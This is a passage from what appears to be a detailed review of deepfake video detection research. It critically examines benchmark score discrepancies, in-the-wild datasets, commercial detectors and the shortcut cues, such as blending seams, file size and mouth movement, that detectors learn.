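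The same detector can score differently when another team reruns it. SBI's own paper reports 0.932 on Celeb-DF v2, but SBI scored 0.794 in a rerun by Li and colleagues, below plain Xception. Most detectors in that rerun used DeepfakeBench's settings and preprocessing, which may not suit a method as sensitive to the edge of the face as SBI. Effort's published score of 0.956 fell to 0.938 in the same rerun and to 0.932 in one by Yermakov and colleagues. On Celeb-DF++, the same two teams' scores for Effort differ by more than six points, at 0.851 and 0.787. That gap is larger than the gap between most detectors that papers rank against each other. However, the teams used different test files. One tested 2,540 fakes, while the other's stated split comes to about 5,100.

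**Missing clips.** The CLIP version of GenD has an AUC of 0.864 on DFDC, excluding 296 missing clips. The remaining clips form about 88% of the real-fake pairs in the full test set. If the detector could only guess on the other pairs, its AUC on the full set would be about 0.82. That would still be good, but the drop is larger than the gap between GenD and Effort on this dataset. Papers whose face detectors fail on different clips use slightly different test sets.

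Yermakov and colleagues tuned GenD using a validation set that resembles some of the test data. The validation set draws on Celeb-DF++, both versions of DeepSpeak, and FFIW, and all four collections are also among the 14 test sets. The researchers kept the test videos out of the validation set, which avoids the most serious kind of overlap. A fifth test set, Celeb-DF v2, has the same real videos as Celeb-DF++.

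On these five datasets, the three GenD variants average 0.870 to 0.889, compared with 0.833 for Forensics Adapter and 0.822 for Effort. On the other nine, they average 0.928 to 0.942, compared with 0.913 for Forensics Adapter and 0.921 for Effort. GenD therefore leads by about four to seven points where its designers had similar data to tune on, and by one to three points where they did not. The larger lead may also be because GenD suits newer datasets better, since most of the five are recent. Still, the smaller lead is the fairer estimate of GenD's advantage on an unseen dataset.

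Training the same detector twice from different random starting points gives different scores, so comparisons based on few training runs can be unreliable. Yermakov and colleagues trained each variant of GenD five times, but the table that compares GenD with other papers' published scores is the only one without the five-run averages. In that table, the CLIP version has 0.960 on Celeb-DF v2 and 0.871 on DFDC, while its five-run averages are 0.946 and 0.864. On Celeb-DF v2, it is ahead of Forensics Adapter with the score in the table but behind it with the average.

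The largest differences remain despite these problems. In the rerun by Li and colleagues, Effort and Forensics Adapter beat Xception on Celeb-DF v2 by 12 and 14 points. But their lead depends on the kind of fake. Forensics Adapter scored 0.751 on Celeb-DF++, below Xception's 0.791. A gap of one or two points between results from two papers is too small to show which detector is better.

### An audited negative result

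Even a comparison inside one paper can mislead if researchers train their own detector more carefully than the baseline. Yan and colleagues found that four specialised detectors built on Xception's backbone did about as well as Xception itself on DF40. After training on face swaps, the four detectors each averaged between 0.714 and 0.747 across three types of fake made from Celeb-DF footage, and Xception averaged 0.740.

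*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (Aliyev and Rustamov, 2026) is the most careful test of this kind. It set out to show that a detector works better on compressed video if it also uses an image's frequencies, meaning how much of the picture is coarse shapes and how much is fine detail. The detector, CAFRL, combines components from earlier research. It adds two frequency-based inputs to EfficientNet-B0, a small image-recognition network, along with an estimator of how heavily the video has been compressed and a training penalty meant to keep the frequency features from varying with compression.

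Before running the comparison, they wrote down that CAFRL would deserve more work only if it beat the strongest baseline on heavily compressed (c40) FF++ videos. To measure the uncertainty, they drew 10,000 random resamples of the 700 test videos, scored both detectors on each resample and took the range that held the middle 95% of the differences in AUC. CAFRL passed only if this whole range lay above zero. If it failed, they would skip the 38 further training runs planned to find out which component helped.

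Such a rule stops researchers from adjusting the comparison until their method wins, but the protection is incomplete here. The researchers had already trained and scored CAFRL, though not the baselines, when they fixed the rule. The evidence for when they fixed it is their own version history, not an outside registry.

CAFRL scored 0.922, while EfficientNet-B0 alone, with a third as many weights, scored 0.959. The difference was 3.7 points (range 2.0 to 5.4), so the detector did clearly worse with the added parts than without them.

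Aliyev and Rustamov looked for mistakes that could have made their own idea look bad and found eight, four of them biased against the frequency inputs. One extra training penalty had been 40 to 120 times as large as the loss for telling real from fake. CAFRL's image network had also been frozen for the first ten passes through the data, then trained at a twentieth of the baseline's learning rate.

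The frequency detector scored 0.9586 when trained with the baseline's recipe and without the extra penalties, while the baseline scored 0.9590. Over three training runs each, the frequency detector averaged 0.9563 and the baseline 0.9565. A second version that used the frequency inputs differently reached 0.962, but the difference was within the noise. The frequency inputs therefore made no measurable difference, though the test could have missed a real gain of less than about 1.5 points.

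Undoing the recipe changes one at a time showed that the image network's learning rate mattered most. Restoring the original rate lowered the score by 4.1 points in the first run and by an average of 3.1 points in two more. Both drops are larger than many of the gains that papers credit to a new design.

The result comes from one way of using frequencies on a small network, tested mainly on FF++ videos, so it does not show that frequency methods fail in general or on other datasets. The frequency part alone reached an AUC of 0.853 on c40 video, so it did carry information. On Celeb-DF v2, the original CAFRL scored 0.705 and the plain network 0.686, with heavily overlapping ranges. Both scores are weak and far below those of the CLIP detectors.

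Aliyev and Rustamov suggest why other papers found gains from frequency features. None of the five detection studies they checked compared its method with a plain network trained on videos at several compression levels. Training this way improved the plain network's results on c40 video by almost ten points, and may provide the robustness that the frequency features were supposed to add.

However, that robustness did not carry over to DFDC. On 1,000 DFDC clips, the network trained on several compression levels scored 11.7 points lower than the same network trained on c23 video alone. This was an exploratory check on clips from DFDC's undamaged training set, so it does not predict the score on the usual test clips, but it does show that a change that greatly improves scores on FF++ can sharply lower them on other footage.

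## Results on deepfakes collected from the internet

In almost all of the tests so far, researchers made the fakes themselves, so they knew which videos were real and usually which program had made each fake. One exception was the half of the DFDC private test that came from the internet, where the winning systems did little better than guessing.

Often nobody knows which program made a video that has circulated online, and each platform that hosts a copy may shrink and compress it again. For *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) gathered 173 political videos from social media and found that most had a resolution below 720p. When they blurred, compressed or rotated the videos further, most detectors' AUC changed by less than a tenth, probably because the videos had already been through similar processing. Collections of online videos usually mix face swaps with lip-syncs, fully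 synthetic clips and ordinary edits. Someone also has to judge afterwards which videos are real, and may get it wrong.

### Face swaps on YouTube and Bilibili

*Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) collected 1,869 face-swap videos in February 2020 from YouTube and the Chinese video site Bilibili. The researchers searched for words such as "deepfake" and kept a video if its title, description or comments called it a deepfake, or if flicker or warping showed it was fake. The collection therefore leans towards fakes made openly for entertainment, because such a search would rarely find fakes meant to deceive.

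Even so, the videos differed from research data. Pu and colleagues could identify the program behind 241 of the YouTube videos, and 94% of those came from DeepFaceLab, which none of the six research datasets they compared had used. About 26% of the videos showed more than one face, and some contained long unaltered stretches. Averaging over all frames would lower the scores of such fakes, so the team gave each frame the score of its most suspicious face and averaged only the highest-scoring frames. They chose the number of frames that gave each detector its best F1 on the test videos, so the results are upper limits.

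Of seven detectors tested on equal numbers of real and fake internet videos, CapsuleForensics did best, with an F1 of 0.77 and a precision of 0.69. Labelling every video fake would have scored an F1 of 0.67, and three of the seven, including Xception, were within 0.01 of that. None of the seven did better on a mixture of the six research datasets, where CapsuleForensics scored 0.66, so the internet videos were no harder for these detectors than unfamiliar research videos.

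Pu and colleagues then retrained CapsuleForensics on 50 of the internet fakes and 120 real videos from research datasets, which raised its F1 to 0.91. Retraining it on 480 research videos instead lowered its F1 to 0.71. Fifty fakes could represent most of this unusually uniform collection, because every Bilibili video came from one app, Zao, and 16 channels had posted three-quarters of the YouTube videos. Retraining on the internet fakes also lowered F1 on DeepfakeTIMIT, one of the research datasets, from 0.53 to 0.14. MesoNet, a much smaller network, got worse even on the internet videos after retraining. Seferbekov's DFDC-winning system scored 0.81 on them without retraining.

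Newer detectors can do well on internet face swaps from around 2020. *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling* (2026) reports 89.4% accuracy on WildDeepfake, a 2020 collection, for a detector trained on four other datasets.

### How Deepfake-Eval-2024 was collected and labelled

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects files and links that users submitted to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website that offered deepfake detection to journalists and fact-checkers from April 2024 and to the public from September. The team added posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The video part has 2,036 clips lasting 45 hours, with 964 fake and 1,072 real. The full dataset, which also includes audio and images, comes from 88 websites and contains speech in 52 languages. The team removed videos without a realistic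 face, but the forgery does not have to be in the face.

Users often submitted videos they could not judge themselves. That makes the dataset a good stress test, but a detector's score on it is not an estimate of how it would do on ordinary traffic. Somebody found each of the real clips suspicious, so a detector would probably raise fewer false alarms on everyday videos. The dataset probably under-represents both obvious fakes and fakes so convincing that nobody questioned them. Nearly half of its clips are fake, a far higher share than on any platform.

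Seven people labelled the clips, three of them experienced and four research interns. They looked for the original recording or a fact-checker's verdict, and then for signs of manipulation, such as lips that did not quite match the sound. They assumed that most recent face swaps use AI, so they labelled a face swap "fake" if it dated from 2023 or later and "unknown" if it was older. They left out every clip labelled "unknown".

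To check the labels, the team's leader reviewed 243 videos that others had labelled and disagreed on 6.6% of them. On only 2.1% of the videos did one person say "real" and the other "fake". Chandra and colleagues conclude that a detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy, which they treat as a lower bound on the accuracy of human analysts. But two people who follow the same checklist can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not show that the labels are correct. This checklist treats crisp lips that match the sound as a sign of a real video, so a flawless lip-sync deepfake with no traceable source could be labelled real. The paper reports no test of the labellers on videos whose origin was known.

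However, wrong labels cannot explain the low scores that follow. If 10% of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect detector would still have an AUC of about 0.90.

### How far the scores fell

Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source video detectors. GenConViT (2023) combines convolutional and transformer networks, FTCN (2021) is the motion-based detector described earlier, and Styleflow (2024) examines a compact code for the style of the face. The table compares the detectors' AUC on the datasets from their original papers with their AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024. The last two columns give results on 40% of the new dataset after further training on the other 60%.

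| Detector | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 75% |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 65% |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 53% |

The paper's abstract gives the fall in AUC for video as 50%, but the average in its table fell from 0.927 to 0.547, a drop of 0.38, or 41% in relative terms. The 50% is probably a mistake, since the abstract's figures for audio (48%) and images (45%) do match relative falls. A relative fall in AUC is also hard to interpret because guessing scores 0.5, not 0, so a 50% fall from 0.927 would be worse than guessing. Measured from 0.5, the three detectors lost about nine-tenths of their average advantage over chance.

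FTCN's earlier score of 0.87 was on Celeb-DF, which it had not trained on, so that score already included the usual loss on an unfamiliar research dataset. FTCN lost another 37 points on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

The results are weaker evidence about the best detectors of 2025. Chandra and colleagues could use only models with published weights and working training code, and none of the three video models uses CLIP or a similar large pretrained encoder. The best CLIP-based detectors are well ahead of FTCN on DFDC, but it is unknown how much of that lead would carry over to Deepfake-Eval-2024.

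The scores also cover other kinds of manipulation, and the paper does not report face swaps separately. GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21.3% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models such as OpenAI's Sora, which generate a whole video. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos where only some of the faces were fake, and 17.4% lower where the forgery was outside the face. A detector that looks only at faces cannot be expected to notice an altered object or background.

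### What further training recovers

Fine-tuning raised the average AUC of the three video models from 0.547 to 0.697, a relative gain of about 27%. (The paper's text gives 57.6%, which doesn't match its tables.) GenConViT was still the best of the three, but it missed 35% of the fakes and flagged 17% of the real videos as fake. Styleflow's accuracy was 53%, the same as labeling every clip real would give.

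The training and test clips came from the same collection and year, so these gains show that labelled examples from the same source as the test clips help, but not how well the retrained models would detect later fakes. Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap on diffusion videos, reducing it to 5.4%, but the gap for forgeries outside the face grew to 35.47%.

A poor training recipe can also make a method look worse than it is. On the image part of the dataset, Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned a single-layer classifier on top of CLIP, and it labelled every image fake, which gave an accuracy of 63%. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) used the same split but adjusted all of the pretrained network's weights, with a carefully chosen learning rate. Two of their networks reached 81%. For one of them, cutting the initial learning rate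 by a factor of ten raised accuracy on the small validation set from 64% to 84%.

Castaneda and colleagues compare their score of 81% with the leading commercial detector's 82%, though the original paper's supplement lists another commercial image model at 86%. Always answering "fake" would have scored 61%. The 81% result covers only still images. It suggests that better tuning might also raise the scores of the fine-tuned video detectors, but they did not test this.

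### Fakes that imitate the ones in circulation

Pirogov and Artemev (2025), of the identity-verification company Sumsub, report in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* that fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.60. Despite the title, they made the fakes themselves, all still images, by using SimSwap and Inswapper to swap faces in three public photo collections. They tested six detectors published between 2019 and 2023. Two exceeded 0.60 on the Inswapper fakes, but three did on the SimSwap fakes.

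SBI did best on SimSwap, at 0.955, but it scored only 0.568 on SimSwap fakes in the DF40 comparison by Chen and colleagues. Knowing which program made a fake is therefore not enough to predict how hard it is to detect. The source images and the way each team put the new face back into the picture may matter as much as the program.

Pirogov and Artemev also altered the fakes as a fraudster might. Shrinking them to at most 128 pixels cut SBI's AUC on SimSwap from 0.955 to 0.386, so it usually rated the shrunken fakes as more genuine than the real photos. JPEG compression raised the AUC of another detector, MAT, from 0.797 to 0.881. The researchers compressed only the fakes, so a detector could identify them by their compression. Social networks compress real and fake uploads alike, so this experiment tests deliberate evasion more than ordinary sharing online.

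### Commercial detectors

Chandra and colleagues also tested six commercial video models, using the versions available in December 2024. Their contracts did not allow them to say which company's model got which score. The best model had an accuracy of 78% and an AUC of 0.79, and the next two had accuracies of 66% and 59%. The best model's precision and recall were both 0.77, which implies that it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the real clips. Its accuracy was only slightly higher than the fine-tuned GenConViT's 75%, and the two figures come from different sets of clips.

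Lin and colleagues tested detection tools on their political videos in September 2025 and named the tools. About 141 of the 173 videos were fake, including simple edits made without AI, so labeling every video fake would have been right 81.5% of the time. The table includes PG-FDD, which had the highest AUC of the twelve academic detectors, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.

| Detector | Accuracy | AUC | Fakes missed |
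|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 77.3% | 0.447 | 10.5% |
| AI or Not | 75.1% | 0.594 | 17.0% |
| Hive Moderation | 44.5% | 0.780 | 66.0% |
| PG-FDD | 80.6% | 0.737 | 4.6% |
| GPT-5 | 68.8% | 0.853 | 36.9% |

None of the three commercial tools beat the program that always answered "fake". Hive had the best AUC of the three but by far the worst accuracy. Lin and colleagues' figures imply that Hive missed about 93 fakes and wrongly flagged only about three of the 32 real videos, so its threshold was too high for this material. This contradicts their statement that it tended to label real videos fake. Incode rejected videos without a large enough face, so its scores cover fewer clips.

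GPT-5 had the highest AUC, possibly because it could look things up online, which Lin and colleagues suggest helps the paid general-purpose models. A model that recognises a famous fake from news coverage may not recognise a new one. With only 32 real videos, modest differences in AUC are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) report the most recent result on the video part of Deepfake-Eval-2024, from a test of their own company's product. The company, BitMind, trains its detectors on a stream of new fakes from an open competition, in which some participants earn rewards for generating fakes that fool the current detectors. Its general video model, frozen in April 2026, had an AUC of 0.822 on 814 clips (95% confidence interval 0.791 to 0.848). That is slightly above the best commercial score from 2024 and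 equal to GenConViT's score after fine-tuning, although Miyachi and Uys did not tune their model on this dataset. Their model did have the advantage of training on material produced well after the test clips.

At a threshold of 0.5, BitMind's model was 73.0% accurate, below the 78% of the best commercial model in the original tests. It classified 86.2% of the real clips correctly but caught only 58.2% of the fakes. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the real clips, it caught 24% of the fakes. The 24% figure is imprecise because 1% of the 429 real clips is only about four videos.

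## What detectors learn from their training data

A detector can learn any feature that separates the real training videos from the fake ones, because doing so lowers the loss. A feature that works on the training videos but doesn't separate real from fake in general is called a shortcut. *RobustSora* (2025), a paper on AI-generated video, credits Geirhos and colleagues with describing shortcut learning and adds that a large network trained on a single source tends to learn whichever cue separates the classes most easily.

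Cross-entropy loss helps explain why learning an easy cue can keep a detector from learning a better one. For each image, training corrects the network's output score in proportion to p − y, where p is the predicted probability of "fake" and y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real image. An untrained network that predicts 0.5 gets a correction of size 0.5. Once an easy cue has raised p to 0.99 on the fakes, the correction is only 0.01, so the network has little incentive to learn a harder cue, even one that would work on other datasets.

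### Traces of the generator

A decoder builds a face by repeatedly enlarging a small grid, which can leave regular patterns in the fine detail. *RobustSora* cites work by Frank and colleagues that found such patterns in GAN images, and describes the patterns as specific to the model that made them.

The traces are strong enough to identify which program made a video. Ahmad, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints*, trained a network to classify videos as real or as the output of one of three programs. It classified 95.9% of 220 test videos correctly, and most of its errors were mixing up the two face-swap programs.

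To see whether detectors depend on such traces, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Identity Leakage*, trained Xception on one FF++ method at a time and tested it on all four, with these AUCs:

| Trained on | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 0.994 | 0.751 | 0.491 | 0.804 |
| Face2Face | 0.876 | 0.995 | 0.652 | 0.659 |
| FaceSwap | 0.701 | 0.617 | 0.994 | 0.687 |
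| NeuralTextures | 0.931 | 0.848 | 0.480 | 0.995 |

DeepFakes and NeuralTextures both generate pixels with a neural network, and a detector trained on either one does fairly well on the other. Both detectors are at chance on FaceSwap, which renders a 3D model without any learning, as one would expect if they had learned the traces of a neural generator. Face2Face doesn't fit this explanation, because it also uses a 3D reconstruction, yet training on it helps more with DeepFakes than with FaceSwap. The four programs also differ in how they blend and how much of the face they change, so this test can't show which feature carried over.

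### The identity of the person

Dong and colleagues attribute detectors' failure on unseen manipulations to "implicit identity leakage," in which a classifier learns to separate real from fake faces by facial appearance. This can happen because a swapped face keeps something of both people and exactly matches neither, so the real and fake faces in a training set look like two different groups of people.

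The researchers first tested whether detectors pick up identity. They froze detectors trained on FF++ and trained a linear classifier to identify the person from the detectors' features. This worked to varying degrees, even on Celeb-DF and a face-recognition dataset, neither of which was in the detectors' training data.

Measuring whether identity affects the verdict is harder. Dong and colleagues reasoned that identity belongs to the face as a whole, so they isolated the part of the detector's output that arises only when all regions appear together. They divided each image into a grid and computed

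I = [f(all) − f(none)] − Σ [f(i) − f(none)]

Here f(all) is the detector's output for the complete image, f(i) its output when only patch i is visible, and f(none) its output for a blank image. They then used I alone as the fake score. Across five networks, the score's AUC ranged from 0.815 to 0.996 on FF++ and from 0.444 to 0.495 on Celeb-DF.

A cue that depends on the whole face therefore works on FF++ and fails elsewhere, but it need not be identity. It could be a seam around the face or a colour mismatch between cheek and neck, since these also involve several patches at once. Remembering individual people can't explain the FF++ result, because the test clips come from different source videos than the training clips. An AUC just below 0.5 means that the cue is nearly useless on Celeb-DF, which is a weaker claim than Dong and colleagues' conclusion that it misleads the detector.

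Their remedy, CADDM, makes the network search small regions for artifacts. It raised a ResNet-34 network's AUC from 0.641 to 0.912 on Celeb-DF and from 0.487 to 0.715 on DFDC. Ordinary augmentation alone reached 0.801 and 0.625, which accounts for more than half of each gain. Dong and colleagues suggest that augmentation disrupts identity information, but blur, noise and JPEG compression also destroy fine generator patterns.

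Identity may be legitimate evidence of a face swap. In *SELFI*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) froze a face-recognition network that had not been trained on fakes and trained only a small classifier on its output. After training on one of FF++'s identity-changing methods, the classifier's AUC fell only from 0.846 on that method to 0.745 on another. A classifier trained on Face2Face fell from 0.826 to 0.523 when tested on DeepFakes, and one trained on NeuralTextures reached only 0.608 on NeuralTextures itself. Face2Face and NeuralTextures change expressions but not identity, so an odd-looking identity is a natural cue only for swaps. Even for swaps, an AUC of 0.745 makes it a weak cue on its own.

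### Background and paired training data

A network can also learn the scene. If a newsroom with a blue wall appears only in a fake training clip, the network can classify that clip correctly from the wall alone. Yermakov and colleagues tested how much this matters while developing GenD. They drew 20 paired and 20 unpaired subsets from the FF++ training videos, with the same real videos and the same number of fakes in each. In the paired subsets, every fake was made from a real video in the subset and shared its background, while the unpaired subsets contained none of the fakes' originals.

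The networks trained on unpaired data fitted their training videos faster but did worse on validation videos from other datasets, and their AUC on those videos declined as training went on. The same happened with other pretrained encoders and other training sets.

Pairing removes the shortcut because the same background appears once with each label. Suppose a network looks only at the background and gives both clips in a pair a fake probability of s. Its average loss on the pair is

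−½ × [ln s + ln(1 − s)]

If a detector gives a real clip and its fake the same score s, its average cross-entropy loss on the pair is lowest at s = 0.5, where it equals 0.693. Memorising the room, the clothes or the camera therefore can't improve on always answering 0.5, and the network can lower its loss further only by using something that differs within the pair. In unpaired data, memorising these details could bring the training loss close to zero.

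Pairing does not remove the cues the face-swap program introduces, because the program still changes the identity, adds a seam and leaves its own patterns. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026), which deals with generated images, notes that a detector may rely on incidental differences in subject matter or overfit to the patterns of the generators it has seen. Pairing addresses only the first problem.

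### Compression and file history

Making a fake usually means decoding a video, changing it and saving it again, so real and fake files can differ in ways unrelated to the face. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) tried to detect fakes using only each file's size divided by the video's length. This score had an AUC of 0.915 on the test set of the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge, a collection of more than a million videos, and 0.858 on a balanced sample of 140 videos from FakeAVCeleb. The five recent detectors compared earlier average 0.954 on FakeAVCeleb.

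On 18,000 DFDC clips, file size alone scored 0.4997 at separating real from fake, which is chance level. Dividing file size by clip length would hardly change this, because all DFDC clips last about ten seconds. Detectors may score low on DFDC partly because clues like file size don't help there.

Astrid and Foteinopoulou leave open whether any detector benefits from the difference in file size. Detectors receive only decoded face crops, so the difference would have to be detectable in the pixels.

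The problem is worse in benchmarks for wholly AI-generated video, because their real clips come from one or two collections. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where the Real Clips Came From* that on one such benchmark, counting the types of frame declared in each file separates real from generated clips with an AUC of 0.999. FF++ is less exposed because its fakes were made from its own real videos.

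### Mouth movement

Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026, *When Stillness Looks Fake*) found a shortcut in how the people in FF++ behave. They ran 16 published detectors on four-second stretches of real conversations and compared each person's scores when speaking and when silent. On a set of YouTube conversations, all 16 tended to give the silent stretches higher fake scores. The probability that a silent stretch outscored a speaking one ranged from 0.523 to 0.862 across the detectors, where 0.5 means no difference. Even with each detector's threshold reset for these videos, the median detector wrongly flagged 7.4% of silent stretches and 2.8% of speaking ones.

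The effect was strongest in detectors that compare frames. To test whether movement was the cause, Cascone and colleagues used LivePortrait, a face-animation program, to alter only the lips of the fakes in Celeb-DF++. DFD-FCG, the CLIP-based video detector, caught 93.5% of them when the lips were still and 50.3% when the lips moved twice as much as normal. Holding the lips still but wide open did not lower detection in this way, so the detector was responding to movement rather than mouth shape.

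Detectors probably learn to rely on mouth movement from FF++. Several of the programs used to make its fakes reduce mouth movement, and its real videos rarely show someone sitting quietly. Its test videos have the same imbalance, so relying on mouth movement doesn't lower a detector's score on the standard test. Cascone and colleagues also trained different classifiers on the same features and found that their FF++ scores were nearly identical, but they differed greatly in how much they penalized silence.

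### The Alpha Blending Hypothesis

The best-tested candidate for what frame-based detectors learn is the seam where the new face meets the original frame. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) argue that the leading detectors trained on FF++ rely mainly on traces of blending, and much less on implausible faces or patterns left by a generator.

One of their tests uses self-blended images, which are real faces blended with altered copies of themselves. SBI trains on these images, which have a seam but no second person and no generated pixels. The team replaced the fakes in nine datasets with self-blended versions of the real videos. The table's last column gives the average of the AUCs that the paper lists for the actual deepfakes in those datasets. GenD-PE is the version of GenD built on Meta's Perception Encoder, and FS-VFM is a detector whose network was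 first trained on unlabelled pictures of faces.

| Detector, trained on FF++ | Self-blended real faces | Actual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| GenD-PE | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Forensics Adapter | 0.974 | 0.919 |
| FS-VFM | 0.906 | 0.925 |

GenD-PE and Forensics Adapter detected self-blended images more easily than real deepfakes, although neither was trained on self-blended images. This is expected for Forensics Adapter, because its designers trained part of it to detect blending traces. GenD has no such component, so its result is better evidence of what detectors learn from their training data.

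The team then trained the Perception Encoder on FF++ with 720 self-blended images added. The network trained on FF++ alone had a mean AUC of 0.893 over 15 datasets. Labelling the added images "fake" raised the mean to 0.911, but labelling them "real" lowered it to 0.828 because the network could no longer use seams as a sign of forgery. CLIP and DINOv3 also did worse on validation data when the self-blended images were labelled "real".

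The drop varies a lot between datasets. AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.767 on FaceShifter and from 0.721 to 0.588 on DeepSpeak v2, but only from 0.798 to 0.785 on DFDC. The average of 0.828 is still far above chance. Either the network uses other cues, or it learned to tell the seams in self-blended images from those in actual deepfakes.

**Brightening.** The third test uses no deepfake software. The team cut out the face in 178 real videos from Celeb-DF v2, brightened it and pasted it back. They also brightened the real comparison videos so that detectors couldn't rely on overall brightness. With a sharp-edged mask, a 10% increase in brightness was enough for GenD-PE to reach an AUC above 0.96. Effort and Forensics Adapter reached about 0.80 and 0.78 at 10%, and both reached about 0.98 at 20%. FS-VFM levelled off near 0.75 even when the face was twice as bright.

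Blurring the edge of the mask weakened the effect. GenD-PE then needed a 60% increase to do as well, and Effort and Forensics Adapter needed 40% to 60% to exceed 0.85. The blurred version is closer to a real deepfake because face-swap programs normally soften the edge. The sharp-edged version shows that a small change can trigger a false alarm on an ordinary edit.

### Which fakes escape

If detectors depend on seams, they should do worse on programs that render the whole frame than on those that paste a face back into it. Yermakov and colleagues compared the six programs in DeepSpeak v2 by the average AUC of six detectors. One of the detectors is their own, BlenD, which trains only on real faces and self-blended copies.

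| Program | Pastes the face back | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Diff2Lip | yes | 0.898 |
| FaceFusion | yes | 0.807 |
| LatentSync | yes | 0.781 |
| HelloMeme | no | 0.697 |
| MEMO | no | 0.684 |
| LivePortrait | no | 0.609 |

All three programs that paste the face back are easier to detect than the other three. Diff2Lip's fakes are the easiest to catch, even though it uses a diffusion model and FF++ contains no diffusion-generated fakes. Yermakov and colleagues attribute this to visible seams where Diff2Lip pastes the face back.

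The programs also do different jobs, so pasting may not be the only reason for the gap. Comparing individual detectors gives some idea of how much pasting contributes. BlenD, which learned only to detect blending, scores 30 points higher on average on the programs that paste than on those that don't. The gap is 20 points for GenD-PE and 12 for FS-VFM, which fits the hypothesis. But it is also 12 for Forensics Adapter, which is far more sensitive to seams than FS-VFM. Some of the difficulty of HelloMeme, MEMO and LivePortrait must therefore come from something other than the missing seam.

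The results are more extreme for whole-face synthesis. On the fully synthetic faces in RedFace, a 2025 image dataset, GenD-PE scored 0.239, Effort 0.297 and Forensics Adapter 0.304. A detector with no useful cue would score about 0.5, but these three usually rated a synthetic face as more genuine than a real photograph. This may be because a face generated in one piece is more uniform than a photograph that people have edited or compressed.

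### Is a blending edge a shortcut?

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the name "Alpha Blending Hypothesis" suggests. FS-VFM reacts much less to seams, yet its mean AUC over the 15 datasets is 0.900, against 0.904 for GenD-PE. A detector can therefore do about as well while relying less on blending, although FS-VFM's score of 0.906 on self-blended images shows that it still relies on blending to some extent.

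Tests with other kinds of blending gave mixed results. Detectors trained on FF++ also recognised self-blended images made with Poisson blending, with AUCs from 0.921 to 0.979, and with Laplacian blending, which mixes coarse and fine detail separately, with AUCs from 0.840 to 0.951. But adding these images to the training data with the label "real" lowered the mean AUC less than alpha blending did, to 0.882 for Poisson and 0.873 for Laplacian, compared with 0.828 for alpha. Labelling them "fake" brought almost no gain.

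These smaller drops show that not every batch of strange images labelled "real" does the same damage. The DeepFakes clips in FF++ went through Poisson blending, so if detectors had learned the exact seams in their training data, the Poisson images should have caused a larger drop than the alpha-blended ones. It seems more likely that detectors respond to a general mismatch between the face and its surroundings, which alpha blending imitates best.

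A face-swap detector can reasonably look for a mismatch between the face and the rest of the frame. The forgery itself causes this mismatch, which is not true of cues such as a blue wall or a large file, and most swap programs still paste a face into an existing frame. The mismatch becomes a shortcut when the user expects the detector to recognise AI-generated content in general. A retouched portrait can have a mismatch without being a deepfake, and a program that generates the whole frame can produce a face swap without one.

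### New fakes labelled real

Detectors often fail on new data by accepting fakes as real. Ahmad and colleagues tested their network on three other datasets and concluded that it still recognised real videos but not fakes from new programs. On DeepfakeTIMIT, it correctly labelled 99.1% of the real videos but only 7.2% of the higher-quality fakes.

Their results support this less well than they appear to. The training set included 320 real clips from DeepfakeTIMIT, and on another dataset, LAV-DF, the network recognised only 63.2% of the real videos. On DFDM it had an AUC of 0.496, so its scores separated real videos from fakes no better than chance. It labelled 99.2% of DFDM's lossless real videos correctly because it labelled nearly everything real, including 98.7% of the fakes. After light compression it did the opposite and labelled more than 99% of the real videos fake. DFDM also has no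 sound, which this network expects as input.

Yan, Wang and colleagues trained Xception on FF++ in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2024), the paper that introduced Effort. The loss on fake images dropped almost at once, while the loss on real images was about 100 times higher. Their explanation is that the fakes came from a few programs and resembled one another, whereas the real faces varied widely, so the easiest approach was to recognize the known fakes and treat everything else as real. In the trained network's features, fakes from unseen programs fell into the same cluster as real images. Two directions accounted for nearly all the variation in those features, which left little room to represent other kinds of fakes.

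*SimLBR* (2026), a paper on generated images, describes "real" as a sink class, the label detectors give to anything that doesn't match a known fake. In *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025), for example, the C2-CLIP detector labelled 949 fake still images real and caught 51, while recognising most of the authentic images. SBI's results on the DFDC preview, described earlier, follow the same pattern.

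A detector with such a rule still flags real videos that resemble its known fakes, such as videos of a person sitting silently or a face with a sharp edge around it. New footage can also shift all the scores at once. Luo and colleagues suggest compression, cameras and later processing as causes.

Cakiroglu and colleagues measured the same problem in AI-generated video. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the real clips in its training benchmark, then ran it on real clips from other collections. Every detector flagged at least 15% of the real clips in at least one other collection, and the highest rate was 100%. Resetting the threshold using real clips from the new collection brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer of the generated clips.

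## Training on artificially blended real faces

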